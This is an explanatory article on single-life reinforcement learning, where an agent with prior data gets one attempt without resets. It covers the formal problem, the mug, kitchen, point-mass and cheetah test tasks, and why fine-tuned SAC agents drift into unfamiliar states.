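# Single-Life Reinforcement Learning: Completing a New Task in One Attempt Without Resets

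## Learning by trial and error when there is only one trial

Single-life reinforcement learning is a machine learning problem in which an agent with experience from one environment must complete a task in a changed one. An agent is a program that chooses actions, often the controller of a robot. The agent gets a single continuous attempt, and nobody helps it or puts it back at the start when something goes wrong. In the standard example, from *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a rescue robot has to retrieve an object from a collapsed building. The robot may have prior knowledge of the intact building but not of the rubble. An earlier workshop paper by Chen and colleagues, with the same main title, uses the example of a rover on another planet that must reach a crater it has never seen, with experience only from Earth. The rover has to reach this particular crater only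 once, so it doesn't need a general skill at reaching craters.

Annie Chen, Archit Sharma, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, of Stanford and Berkeley, introduced the name "single-life reinforcement learning" in 2022, in the workshop paper and then at the NeurIPS conference. The idea of learning without restarts is older. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote about learners in "realistic, non-resettable environments" in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (1999). The terms still vary. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) classes single-life learning as "single-shot learning", its term for acquiring a skill in one continual deployment.

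### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step, it observes the *state* of its environment (for the rescue robot, its position, joint angles and camera image) and picks an *action*, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

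The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the agent arrived. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards,

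$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$.

Discounting makes distant rewards count for less. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight; with $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.1%. The choice of $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, computed the best paths in a grid world where the direct route runs beside a cliff and gusts of wind sometimes push the agent towards it. A low discount factor favours a long detour away from the cliff, because the distant goal weighs little against the risk of a fall, while a high one favours the short, risky route.

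The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows its policy. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy, so an agent with good Q-values can compare actions directly. The agent estimates Q-values from experience, usually by *bootstrapping*. After each step, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. A reward therefore changes the estimate for the step that produced it first, and the estimates for earlier steps only through later updates.

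This is slow when the reward is *sparse*, meaning that it comes only at or near success, because there is nothing to pass back before the first success. The problem is worse for the rescue robot. If its only reward comes when it grips the object, the first useful signal arrives as the attempt ends.

Many experiments on learning without resets, including all the main comparisons of Chen and colleagues, build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). SAC alternates between training two neural networks. The critic learns to estimate Q-values for the current policy, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to give more probability to actions with high Q-value estimates. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), which may come from an older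 policy or a different one. To keep the agent exploring, SAC also adds a bonus for randomness. It maximises the expected sum of $r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$, where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. For single-life learning, the replay buffer is more important than the bonus because an engineer can fill it with experience from before the attempt.

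### What a reset does besides starting over

Ordinary training consists of *episodes*. An episode runs from a starting state until success, failure or a time limit, and then a *reset* puts the agent and its surroundings back into a starting state. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, but on a real robot a person or a machine has to do it. In *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a human operator restores the scene after each episode while the computer updates the policy. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores it through a series of tool calls. Resets are also frequent. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that they usually happen every 100 to 1,000 steps, which is typically a few seconds to a few minutes of operation.

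A reset also rescues an agent that gets stuck. A rover that wedges itself between two rocks in one episode begins the next on open ground. It never has to learn how to get free, and its recorded experience contains little about what happens after getting stuck. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that a reset can also refill resources the agent has used up and undo changes it has made.

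According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, most training setups for robot navigation rescue the robot by resetting the simulation at its first collision. These setups therefore discard the experience that begins with the robot up against an obstacle. The researchers trained a SAC agent with a reset only at the second collision, and its success rate in a layout it had not trained on was 80%, against 74% under the usual rule. The gain is modest, but the later reset was the only change.

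Sharma and colleagues measured how much ordinary learning depends on resets by varying the interval between them from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. They trained SAC agents on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a fish that has to swim to a goal, and both did much worse as resets became rarer. The cheetah's problem was numerical instability in learning. Each Q-value estimate depends on the next, and without episode ends this chain grows too long. Cutting the chain artificially every 1,000 steps largely fixed the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish. A cheetah on an endless plain can practise its gait anywhere, whereas a fish that has reached its goal must leave it before it can practise again. Maps of the visited states in other tasks fit this explanation. Agents with resets stayed near the start and the goal, while without resets a gripper drifted into the corners of its table and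 a walking robot strayed far from its goals.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of resets with a newer benchmark, *CRONOS*. They took large pretrained robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and trained them further on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. One policy, OpenVLA, reached 65% success with a reset before every task, 37% with a reset every 320 steps, and 0% with a reset every 2,560 steps. Between resets, objects drifted from their usual places until some fell off the table or lay beyond the arm's reach, after which no action could earn a reward.

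The researchers then kept the longest reset interval for a second policy, SpatialVLA, but added a script that checked for such hopeless scenes between tasks and reset only those. Success rose from 14% to 64%, about what the same policy had achieved with a reset before every task. In both conditions, the arm returned to a fixed pose after each task. The script also beat periodic resetting when both were limited to 1,000 resets, so extra resets alone do not explain the gain. In this benchmark, then, frequent resets had helped mostly by rescuing the robot from scenes it could not repair. Such a scene is a *trap*, a state from which no action can complete the task any more, and Chen and colleagues assume that single-life tasks contain none.

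Some tasks hardly need resets. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which it can leave only by rocking back and forth to build momentum. Randomly returning the car to its starting point sped up learning when the valley was deep and the only reward lay at the goal. It gave no benefit when the valley was shallow, or when a small penalty at every step gave the agent feedback along the way. Resets seem to help most when the agent is unlikely to succeed by chance and the reward is sparse, which are also the conditions a single-life agent is likely to face.

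Training with frequent resets can also make a policy less robust to new starting positions. Sharma and colleagues took policies that had learned to move a mug to a goal and started them from positions all over the table. Performance dropped by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets, and by 2% and 14.3% for two policies trained with almost none. This is one simple simulated task, but it suggests that an agent trained in the usual way may perform poorly in the very states it will reach during an attempt without resets.

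### Earlier experience and unfamiliar states

A single-life agent has no resets, but it does have *prior data*, experience recorded before the attempt. The data may come from human demonstrations or from the agent's own earlier training, and they can be far from perfect. For most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues recorded agents that had not finished learning. The prior data are collected in the *source environment*, and the attempt takes place in a changed one, the *target environment*. *Pretraining* fits a policy and its Q-values to the source environment. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on new experience, which here happens during the attempt.

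The differences between the two environments produce a *distribution shift*, meaning the agent encounters different states, or the same states in different proportions. A state similar to those in the prior data is a *familiar state*, and one unlike them is an *out-of-distribution state*. A neural network returns an action or a Q-value for any input. Its output is based on experience when the state is familiar and is closer to a guess when the state is out-of-distribution, but the two kinds of output look the same.

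A trained policy can fail after only a small change in its starting conditions. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, trained a small home-built robot arm to put a cube into a tray, using human demonstrations that all began with the arm in the same home pose. When run on its own, the policy succeeded the first time. They then ran it in a loop with a second policy that took the cube back out, so that each episode began wherever the arm had last stopped, and it failed five times out of five. The cube and tray were the same as before, and only the arm's starting pose differed. This failure went away once they made the arm return to its home pose between episodes.

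That return is a small reset, and a fixed routine could carry it out because nothing stood in the way. A robot under rubble has no such routine, so it has to work out during the attempt how to get from an unfamiliar state back to one where its experience applies.

### Learning a policy or finishing a task

Unlike single-life reinforcement learning, much of the research on learning without resets aims to produce a policy for repeated use. It reduces the number of resets because they are tedious and expensive for people to perform. Lecture slides from Stanford's *RL for Robots* illustrate the difference with a robot chef, which is judged by the quality of its policy at the end of training, and a Mars rover, which is judged by the reward it collects over its life.

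Reward collected during training and the performance of the final policy can rank the same methods in opposite order. Sharma and colleagues compared a plain SAC agent with R3L, which alternates between practising the task and pushing the robot into states it has seldom visited. On the mug task, R3L's final policy scored 0.96 out of 1, and the plain agent's scored 0.32. Yet during training the plain agent collected about twelve times as much reward per step (0.012 against 0.001). An agent that only maximises reward can stay at the goal once it gets there, while an agent that practises has to keep leaving.

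Single-life learning falls on the rover's side of this division but is narrower, because the attempt ends when the agent completes its one task. The agent gets no credit for practice or for ending up with a good policy. Chen and colleagues tested a method from the other side, MEDAL, in this setting. MEDAL trains one policy to do the task and a second to return the agent to states from demonstrations, so that the first can try again. On a single-life version of the mug task, with a limit of 200,000 steps, MEDAL succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, while plain fine-tuning with SAC succeeded in 7 of 10. Ten runs are too few to rank the two methods with any confidence, but the difference is in the expected direction, because MEDAL uses up steps going back to practise when only the first completion counts.

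## The problem stated exactly, and the tasks used to test it

Chen and colleagues build the formal problem from two Markov decision processes and a dataset. The prior data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{prior}}$ are transitions from the source environment $\mathcal{M}_{\text{source}}$. The agent makes its attempt in the target environment

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{target}} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tilde{\mathcal{P}}, R, \tilde{\rho}_0, \gamma).$$

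The states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, reward function $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are the same in both environments. The transition probabilities $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ (the *dynamics*) and the distribution of starting states $\tilde{\rho}_0$ can change, as the tildes indicate. After the collapse, the rescue robot has the same body and must fetch the same object. But a concrete slab may now block it when it drives forward, which is a change in dynamics, and it may have to start from a window instead of the front door, which is a change in starting state.

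The agent has to maximise

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{h} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $h$ is the length of the attempt and may be infinite. The attempt ends when the agent completes the task. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is an expected value, and it scores a fixed policy. Here $J$ is the reward from one run, and the agent may change its policy at any step of that run. Exploration and learning therefore count against the agent whenever they delay success.

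If the only reward is a 1 on success, the sum reduces to $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the agent succeeds, so a higher $J$ means an earlier finish. But $J$ is awkward as a practical measure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Chen and colleagues use, $J$ is about 0.00004 for finishing at step 1,000 and practically zero for finishing at step 10,000, although the robot has fetched the object in both cases. They report success rates and numbers of steps instead.

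The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent always finishes at step 200, and another finishes at step 100 half the time and at step 10,000 the other half. The second agent has the higher expected $J$ (0.18 versus 0.13), but it takes 5,050 steps on average, compared with 200 for the first.

The definition sets no limit on how much the two environments may differ, so it includes problems in which the prior data are useless or even misleading. Chen and colleagues expect any method's success to depend strongly on how similar the environments are, but they find it difficult to state a precise condition. An experiment therefore supports a method only for changes of roughly the size tested. The reward function stays the same, so the agent never has to work out a new goal, and they leave changed rewards to future work.

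### Every mistake can be recovered from

A *sink state* is a state that the agent can never leave. Chen and colleagues assume that the target environment has no sink states apart from success, so that the agent can recover from any mistake on its own. Strictly, the absence of sink states isn't enough for that. A rover at the bottom of a steep pit can drive around in circles, so no single position is a sink, but it will never get out. Recovery requires the stronger condition that the agent can still reach success from every state it can get into.

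Sharma and colleagues use a related condition in their work on learning without resets. They call an environment reversible if it is *ergodic*, which means roughly that the agent can get from any state to any other. A single-life agent does not need full reversibility. A rover that rolls down a slope too steep to climb cannot go back, but it can still succeed if the crater it is looking for is in the valley. For environments that are not reversible, Sharma and colleagues let the agent request outside help, which a single-life agent cannot do.

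Under the no-trap assumption in *You Only Live Once*, the agent cannot die, and a mistake only loses time. A single-life robot that drops its object can pick it up again, and it can keep trying other routes through the rubble if some are blocked. Its only limitation is that nobody puts it back at the start. This differs from what people usually mean by having no second trial, as when a bomb disposal technician cuts the wrong wire and cannot try again.

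The motivating examples fit the assumption poorly. Besides the collapsed building, Chen and colleagues mention a burning one, where a robot could fall through a floor or the fire could destroy the object. If traps are possible, exploration can ruin the attempt, which changes the theory.

Even without traps, the agent may fail to recover from a mistake because it doesn't find the way back. A finite $h$ can also make recovery impossible, for example when 1,000 steps remain and the way back takes 1,200.

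### How the problem differs from its neighbours

Several older problems share part of this definition. The table compares what the agent starts with, what it may practise and what counts as doing well.

| Setting | The agent starts with | It may practise | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-life reinforcement learning | Fixed prior data from a related environment | Nothing beforehand in the target environment; all learning there uses up the attempt | Completing the task once, as early as possible |
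| Regret minimisation | Usually no prior data | Anything, but every step counts | Reward lost compared with the best policy |
| Continuing learning | Usually no prior data | Anything, but every step counts | Average reward per step over an unlimited life |
| Reset-free training | Sometimes demonstrations | The task and ways of undoing it, throughout training | Quality of the policy when it later starts from normal states |
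| Zero-shot transfer | A trained policy | Nothing in the new environment | Performance without further learning |
| Meta-learning | A collection of training tasks | Adapting to those tasks, over and over | Performance on a new task after a little experience |

Regret minimisation is the most similar existing problem, and Chen and colleagues call their setup essentially the same. *Regret* is the reward that the best possible policy would have collected minus the reward that the agent did collect. The best policy's reward is fixed for a given environment, so an agent that maximises $J$ also minimises regret. The two problems differ mainly in emphasis. Research on regret is usually theoretical work on exploration, while Chen and colleagues study a special case that resembles robotics, with prior data and a single task.

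Continuing learning also allows no resets, but it measures something else. In the definition that Sharma and colleagues give, the score of a learning algorithm is its long-run average reward. If $G_h$ is the total reward that the algorithm can expect to collect up to step $h$, the score is the value that $G_h / h$ approaches as $h$ grows without limit.

Long-run average reward suits a robot that has to keep a home clean, but not a task that needs doing once, because it ignores how long the robot takes to finish. If a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches its goal, its long-run average is 1 whether it took 100 steps to get there or 100,000.

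In reset-free training, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, an algorithm outputs both an action $a_t$ to take now and a policy $\pi_t$, its best guess at how to do the task, at every step. Only the policy is scored, by its expected reward in hypothetical runs from the normal starting states, and the algorithm should raise that score to the best possible value as quickly as it can. A robot learning to close a door therefore has good reason to open it again, which would only waste time in a single-life attempt.

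The two settings share the difficulty of exploring without resets. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) studied training without returning a robot's body to a starting position. On a modified version of a standard simulated reaching task, the SAC agent explored the state space poorly and learned much more slowly or not at all. They recovered the lost performance by making the policy more random whenever results got worse or stopped improving, which also worked on a real robot with a camera. This rule would be hard to apply in a single-life task with a sparse reward, because the reward stays at zero until the end and so always looks stalled.

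Zero-shot transfer and meta-learning both put the work into training before the attempt. In the zero-shot tests of CompoSuite, a robotics benchmark that Meinert and colleagues review, a trained policy faces new combinations of robot, object, objective and obstacle without further learning. A single-life agent may keep learning during its attempt, for tens of thousands of steps. Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts well, and the algorithm can often influence which experience it collects in preparation. A single-life agent has only a fixed dataset to prepare from, and that data may not have been collected to help it adapt.

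### Several trials instead of one

Language agents, in which a language model chooses the actions, often get more than one trial. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on computer tasks, such as buying a product that fits a description in a simulated online shop. An agent had up to six complete trials at each task, each starting from a reset, and stopped at its first success. The score was the share of tasks solved within the six trials. The model's parameters never changed, so the agent could learn only from text, such as notes on what had gone wrong, which it could read in its next trial.

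The experiments indicate roughly how much resets alone help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent failed 157 of 640 first trials on MiniWoB, one of the two sets of tasks. It then retried with no memory of its failure and solved 76 of the 157 within the five remaining trials. This raised overall success from 75% to 87% without any learning between trials. VEX², the proposed method, uses a language model to divide the remaining trials among different strategies, and it solved 118 of the 157.

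A single-life agent can also try again, but only from the state in which its last failure left it. In the simulated shop, buying the wrong product ends the trial, and the next trial starts as though the agent had bought nothing. Without that reset, the purchase would be irreversible, a kind of mistake that single-life reinforcement learning assumes does not occur. Bai and colleagues list irreversible actions among the questions their benchmark does not resolve.

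### A passing mention in continual learning

The 2026 review of continual reinforcement learning by Meinert and colleagues cites the single-life problem only in passing, although the problem seems to belong to that field, which studies agents that keep learning throughout a long deployment. The citation appears in a remark about tuning. Researchers commonly try out settings such as the learning rate on complete lifetimes and keep the best ones. Meinert and colleagues object that this can leak information that an agent with only one life could not have, and they cite Chen and colleagues as one of three references for this point.

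The objection applies to single-life experiments. If a researcher runs a full attempt with each of five learning rates and reports the best, the agent has benefited from four extra lives, which the setting does not allow. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by using default settings for SAC.

In their review, Meinert and colleagues want agents that learn during deployment, without resets or signals that announce a new task. A single-life attempt can meet all three conditions. But it ends at the first success, so it cannot show whether an agent keeps its old skills or can still learn new ones, both central concerns of the review. The review's table of benchmarks includes EARL, which Sharma and colleagues created for reset-free training, but none of the single-life tasks.

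### Four test tasks

Chen and colleagues designed four simulated tasks. Two of them change the starting states and two change the dynamics.

In the **mug task**, adapted from EARL, a gripper has to carry a mug to a marked place on a table. The table extends from −2.8 to 2.8 in both directions. In the prior data, the mug always starts at (2.5, 0), and the goal is one of four places. In the attempt, the mug starts about a quarter of the table's width away from there, near (2.7, 1.5) or (2.7, −1.5), with a random offset of up to 0.15 in each direction. The goal is one of two of those four places. The gripper attaches itself to the mug when it is close enough, so the task does not test grasping. The reward is 1 when the mug is within 0.15 of its goal, and 0 otherwise.

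**The kitchen.** A simulated Franka robot arm has to close a microwave and a hinged cabinet. In the prior data, only one of the two is ever open, but the attempt starts with both open. The unfamiliar part comes first, because once the agent has closed one door, the scene again resembles the prior data. The reward at each step depends on how far the doors and the arm are from their goal positions.

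In the **point mass** task, a point has to travel from (0, 0) to within 2 units of (100, 0), and it can move by up to 1 unit in each direction per step. The prior data were collected without wind, but during the attempt, wind pushes the point up by 0.8 to 0.9 units and back by 0.2 units at every step. The agent gets a reward only at the goal.

An agent that knew about the wind could steer against it and reach the goal in about 123 steps. An agent that heads straight to the right, as it would without wind, is about 106 units directly above the goal after 125 steps. It can descend against the wind by at most about 0.15 units per step, so it needs roughly 700 more steps to come back down. The goal always remains within reach, but correcting this one mistake takes almost six times as long as the whole journey should have taken.

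**The cheetah.** A simulated cheetah has to reach position 300 on a track. In the attempt, there are 10 hurdles between positions 7 and 260, but the prior data contain none. The agent's state includes no information about the hurdles or the finish. At every step, the agent gets a reward for the distance gained, minus a small penalty for effort. Chen and colleagues modified the simulation so that a cheetah that lands on its back can get up again, though with difficulty, which in effect built the no-trap assumption into the physics.

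For each source environment, the prior data are the last 50,000 transitions of a SAC agent trained there with ordinary resets. Training stopped before the agent had mastered its task, after 150,000 steps for the cheetah, 350,000 for the mug and the point mass, and 950,000 for the kitchen. In the main experiments, the agent also began its attempt with the policy and Q-values from this training, so it had learned from up to 19 times as much experience as the prior data contain. A further experiment replaced these data with human-style demonstrations, 10 for the mug and 3 for the point mass, and the policy started untrained.

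An attempt could last up to 200,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues equate 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps with a few hours to a few days of robot operation. Chen and colleagues ran each method 10 times, with a different random seed (a number that fixes the chance events in a run) each time, so each method was tested on ten agents with one life each. They counted the successes and calculated the mean and median number of steps, recording a failed attempt as 200,000 steps.

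The agents began to update their networks only after the first 1,000 steps, so an agent that solves the point-mass task in fewer steps does so without learning during the attempt. Before an agent fails the task, it has time to overshoot the goal and come back more than 200 times.

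## Why fine-tuning a pretrained agent loses its way

Chen and colleagues pretrained ten SAC agents on the point-mass task without wind, then let each keep learning during its attempt. Only one reached the goal, and the average they report implies it took about 181,000 steps.

### How the agent gets lost

Without wind, the agent could reach the goal by going right. If it still goes right in the attempt, it chooses the action (1, 0), and the wind adds about (−0.2, 0.85). Assuming its displacement is the sum of the two, it moves by about (0.8, 0.85) per step and is near (80, 85) after 100 steps. Steering against the wind would instead bring it to the goal in about 125 steps.

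The agent could also succeed without learning about the wind. If it always headed straight for the goal from its current position, moving one unit per step, it would arrive in about 500 steps, because the wind pushes it only about 0.87 units per step. Its main problem is that it doesn't know what to do away from the line between start and goal. An agent that can more or less do the task without wind has little reason to leave that line, so the prior data probably contain few states like (80, 85).

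The pretrained agent's Q-values for states outside its data are extrapolations. Suppose the network has learned mainly that value rises from left to right, which was true in its data. It will then rate (80, 85) about as highly as (80, 0). Without wind, (80, 0) was 18 steps from success, so its value was $0.99^{18} \approx 0.83$. In the wind, the slow descent from (80, 85) to the goal takes about 550 steps, so the true value of that state is about 0.004.

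Extrapolation can make Q-values too high or too low, but overestimates do more harm. Training makes the policy prefer actions with high Q-values, so it steers the agent towards states whose values are overestimated. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the same effect in agents that learn only from recorded data, where maximising over uncertain estimates inflates them and the policy learns to pursue value that doesn't exist.

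With a sparse reward, visiting an overrated state corrects its estimated value very slowly. Suppose the Q-value is 0.5 throughout an unfamiliar region. The agent receives a reward of 0 there, so an update moves the estimate towards 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. One full pass over the region removes 1% of the error, and halving it takes 69 passes. Chen and colleagues roughly double this rate by leaving out the next state's estimate at every hundredth step, which they do for numerical stability. Even a complete correction would only lower the region's values to about zero, which would give the agent no guidance back to familiar states.

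Prior data also dominates learning at first. The replay buffer contains 50,000 transitions of it, and each update draws 256 transitions from the whole buffer. When the updates begin, after 1,000 steps, only about 5 of the 256 come from the windy environment. In most of the others, an action to the right moves the agent straight right.

In ordinary training, a reset would soon put the agent back at (0, 0). Here, an agent whose vertical actions average zero drifts up to the environment's upper edge, at 200, after about 235 steps, long before its first update. Random exploration won't bring it back. Over 100 steps, vertical actions drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 typically move the agent about 6 units, while the wind moves it up 85.

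Chen and colleagues plot the paths of one fine-tuned agent on this task and of the mug in one attempt at the mug task. Both stray from the prior data and fail to recover. They blame overestimated Q-values in unfamiliar states, but that part of the explanation is an inference because they don't plot the Q-values.

A real robot arm stalled in much the same way in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a learning system called SERL recorded data of a peg-insertion task but no pretrained policy or Q-values. The arm often drifted into positions outside the data and stopped there, and after 50 minutes of training it succeeded in 0 of 20 tests. The researchers used random resets during training, so drift is not unique to single-life learning, but without resets nothing limits how long it lasts.

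### Exploring more, imitating more, or not learning at all

Chen and colleagues also tested four other versions of SAC, none of which rewards the agent for returning to familiar states. The first adds an exploration bonus for reaching states unlike those the agent has already visited. The second keeps the pretrained policy fixed during the attempt. The third adds a *cloning loss*, which penalizes the policy during training for departing from the actions in the prior data. The fourth has no pretraining and learns from scratch during the attempt. The table gives successes out of 10, with the median number of steps in brackets.

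| Version of SAC | Mug | Point mass | Cheetah | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7 (157,200) | 1 (200,000) | 5 (138,200) | 6 (122,300) |
| Fine-tuning with exploration bonus | 7 (51,400) | 1 (200,000) | 3 (200,000) | 4 (200,000) |
| No learning during the attempt | 2 (200,000) | 0 (200,000) | 3 (200,000) | 0 (200,000) |
| Fine-tuning with cloning loss | 6 (1,500) | 0 (200,000) | 7 (60,600) | 6 (71,700) |
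| From scratch | 8 (98,800) | 8 (112,900) | 0 (200,000) | 3 (200,000) |

The fixed policies did badly, so learning during the attempt helps. Three of the ten cheetahs still got past all the hurdles with their old way of running, in about 12,000 steps on average.

The exploration bonus seems to have sped up the mug task, but it didn't increase the number of successes on any task. One likely reason is that the bonus is highest in unfamiliar states, while a lost agent is already in such states and needs an incentive to leave them.

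With the cloning loss, six of the ten agents completed the mug task. The averages imply that these six needed only about 1,300 steps each, while the other four used all 200,000 without succeeding. Imitation evidently helps an agent that is still close to its data but does little for one that has strayed from it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the cloning loss helps only when the dynamics stay the same. Their cheetah results don't fit this very well, because the hurdles change the dynamics and cloning still gave the best result of the five versions. It may matter more whether the old actions are still roughly right. The cheetah still has to run forwards between hurdles. In the wind, however, the old action is wrong at every step, and imitating it carries the agent to the upper edge.

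### When an untrained agent does better

The most surprising result is that on the point mass, an agent learning from scratch succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, while the pretrained agent succeeded in only one. A gap that large is hard to attribute to luck. This is *negative transfer*, in which earlier learning leads to a worse result than no earlier learning. Chen and colleagues give the mug task as their example of counterproductive pretraining, but the point mass is much better evidence, because the difference on the mug task was only one run (8 against 7).

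Pretraining could not help much on the point mass. Moving a point takes no skill, so pretraining mainly taught the agent where to go, and the wind made that knowledge misleading. A cheetah, by contrast, has to learn how to run, and none of the ten reached the finish without pretraining. Learning from scratch was also slow on the point mass, where the eight successful runs took about 100,000 steps on average to complete a 125-step journey.

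It is less clear which part of the pretraining did the harm. An agent that learns from scratch lacks the old policy, the old Q-values and the windless transitions in the buffer, and Chen and colleagues did not remove these one at a time. They do show that the damage can be avoided. With the same pretraining plus a reward for resembling good prior data, the agent succeeded 8 times in 10, with a median of only 1,700 steps.

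An experiment by Farrahi and Mahmood suggests that Q-values that change little may be part of the problem. They trained a simulated arm without timed resets or SAC's bonus for randomness. The arm kept reaching goals when they replaced its Q-function with a new random one at every step, but when they kept one random Q-function throughout, it reached none in the second half of the run. An agent keeps favoring the same movements if its Q-function never changes, and visits more places if the Q-function changes a lot. An untrained agent's Q-values should change more than a pretrained agent's. But the experiment is only a loose parallel to fine-tuning, because Q-values learned in the ordinary way did no better than the fixed ones.

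Pretraining can also reduce a network's *plasticity*, its capacity to learn something new. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, examined this in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm. They compared the average reward of the pretrained policy with that of the recorded data:

- In 32 combinations the policy was clearly better than the data. Methods that stayed close to the policy then won 24 times.
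- In 23 combinations the policy was clearly worse, and methods that kept training on the data won 19 times. In 13 of these 23, it was better still to reset the networks to random weights and keep only the data.

So discarding pretrained weights can help even when the environment hasn't changed. But a single-life agent can't easily apply the rule, because it would have to run its policy several times in the target environment to find out how good it is. When there is wind, both options are poor, since the policy and the data come from the same windless environment.

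### Methods built for repeated use

Two methods from related fields did worse than plain fine-tuning on the mug task. MEDAL, which repeatedly returns to states from demonstrations to practise, and Progressive Networks, a method for learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones, each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

MEDAL is very good at this task when it can practise. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022), its final policy scored 0.98 out of 1, while plain SAC scored only 0.80, even with ordinary resets. MEDAL runs its task policy until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of steps, then switches to the returning policy. The returning policy is rewarded for reaching any state in the demonstrations, whether near the start or near the goal, so the task policy gets a mixture of hard and easy starting points.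 In a single life, the switch can come when the mug is almost at its goal, and the returning policy may then move it away again.

Progressive Networks are designed for an agent that must still do all its earlier tasks after learning new ones. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) describes adding a new network for each task and connecting it to the older ones, which stay unchanged. An agent that has to move one mug once gains nothing from keeping its old skill intact. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) also points out that the connections force the new network to take in features from every earlier one, including irrelevant features that can make it perform worse than if it had learned the task alone. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this (3 successes, against 8 from scratch), although the earlier task was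 closely related to the new one.

### Pretrained Q-values fail in unchanged environments too

Since 2022, researchers have studied more closely how Q-values change when an agent moves from *offline* training, which uses only recorded data, to *online* training, in which it acts and learns at the same time. They have mostly kept the environment the same, so the damage they find comes from the switch to online training. A single-life agent also faces a changed environment.

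Zhou, Peng and colleagues found that Q-values can fall sharply when fine-tuning begins. To avoid overestimation, many offline algorithms deliberately give low values to actions missing from the data. Once the agent acts for itself, it soon takes such actions. Bootstrapping then spreads their low values to earlier and earlier states, in what the researchers call a downward spiral. On one simulated kitchen task, the success rate of two algorithms dropped to nearly zero and never recovered. By the time the Q-values rose again, the policy had lost its skill. Deliberately low values can't be the whole cause, because one of the two algorithms doesn't use them.

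The spiral was worst when the researchers discarded the recorded data before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues kept their data, and standard SAC has no rule that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, so overestimation is the more likely error in their agents. In both cases, the problem begins when the agent updates one value estimate using another that is itself a guess.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues address this problem with a warm-up, in which the pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps without any updates. Learning then starts from these new transitions. On the peg-insertion task, a pretrained robot arm improved from 13 successes out of 20 to 20 out of 20 after 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning. *FORCE* (2026) describes a similar warm-up for large robot policies, with the new data mixed into the old.

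A warm-up helps only if the old policy visits useful states. On the point mass, a policy that kept going right would spend over 95% of its 5,000 steps pressed into the upper right corner. Chen and colleagues' agents already had a short warm-up, collecting 1,000 steps before their first update.

Pretraining the Q-values may not even be worth it. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one pretrained policy on six robot-arm tasks, with either pretrained or random Q-values. The pretrained values gave little or no advantage, and on several tasks they made learning worse. The researchers' explanation is that these values estimate how well the old policy will do after each action, while fine-tuning needs values for the improved policy it is trying to reach. The mismatch remained even when the old policy succeeded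 almost every time. Results improved by 26% on average when the researchers trained several policies on the same data and ran each of them in the environment first, so that the Q-function could learn from more varied actions.

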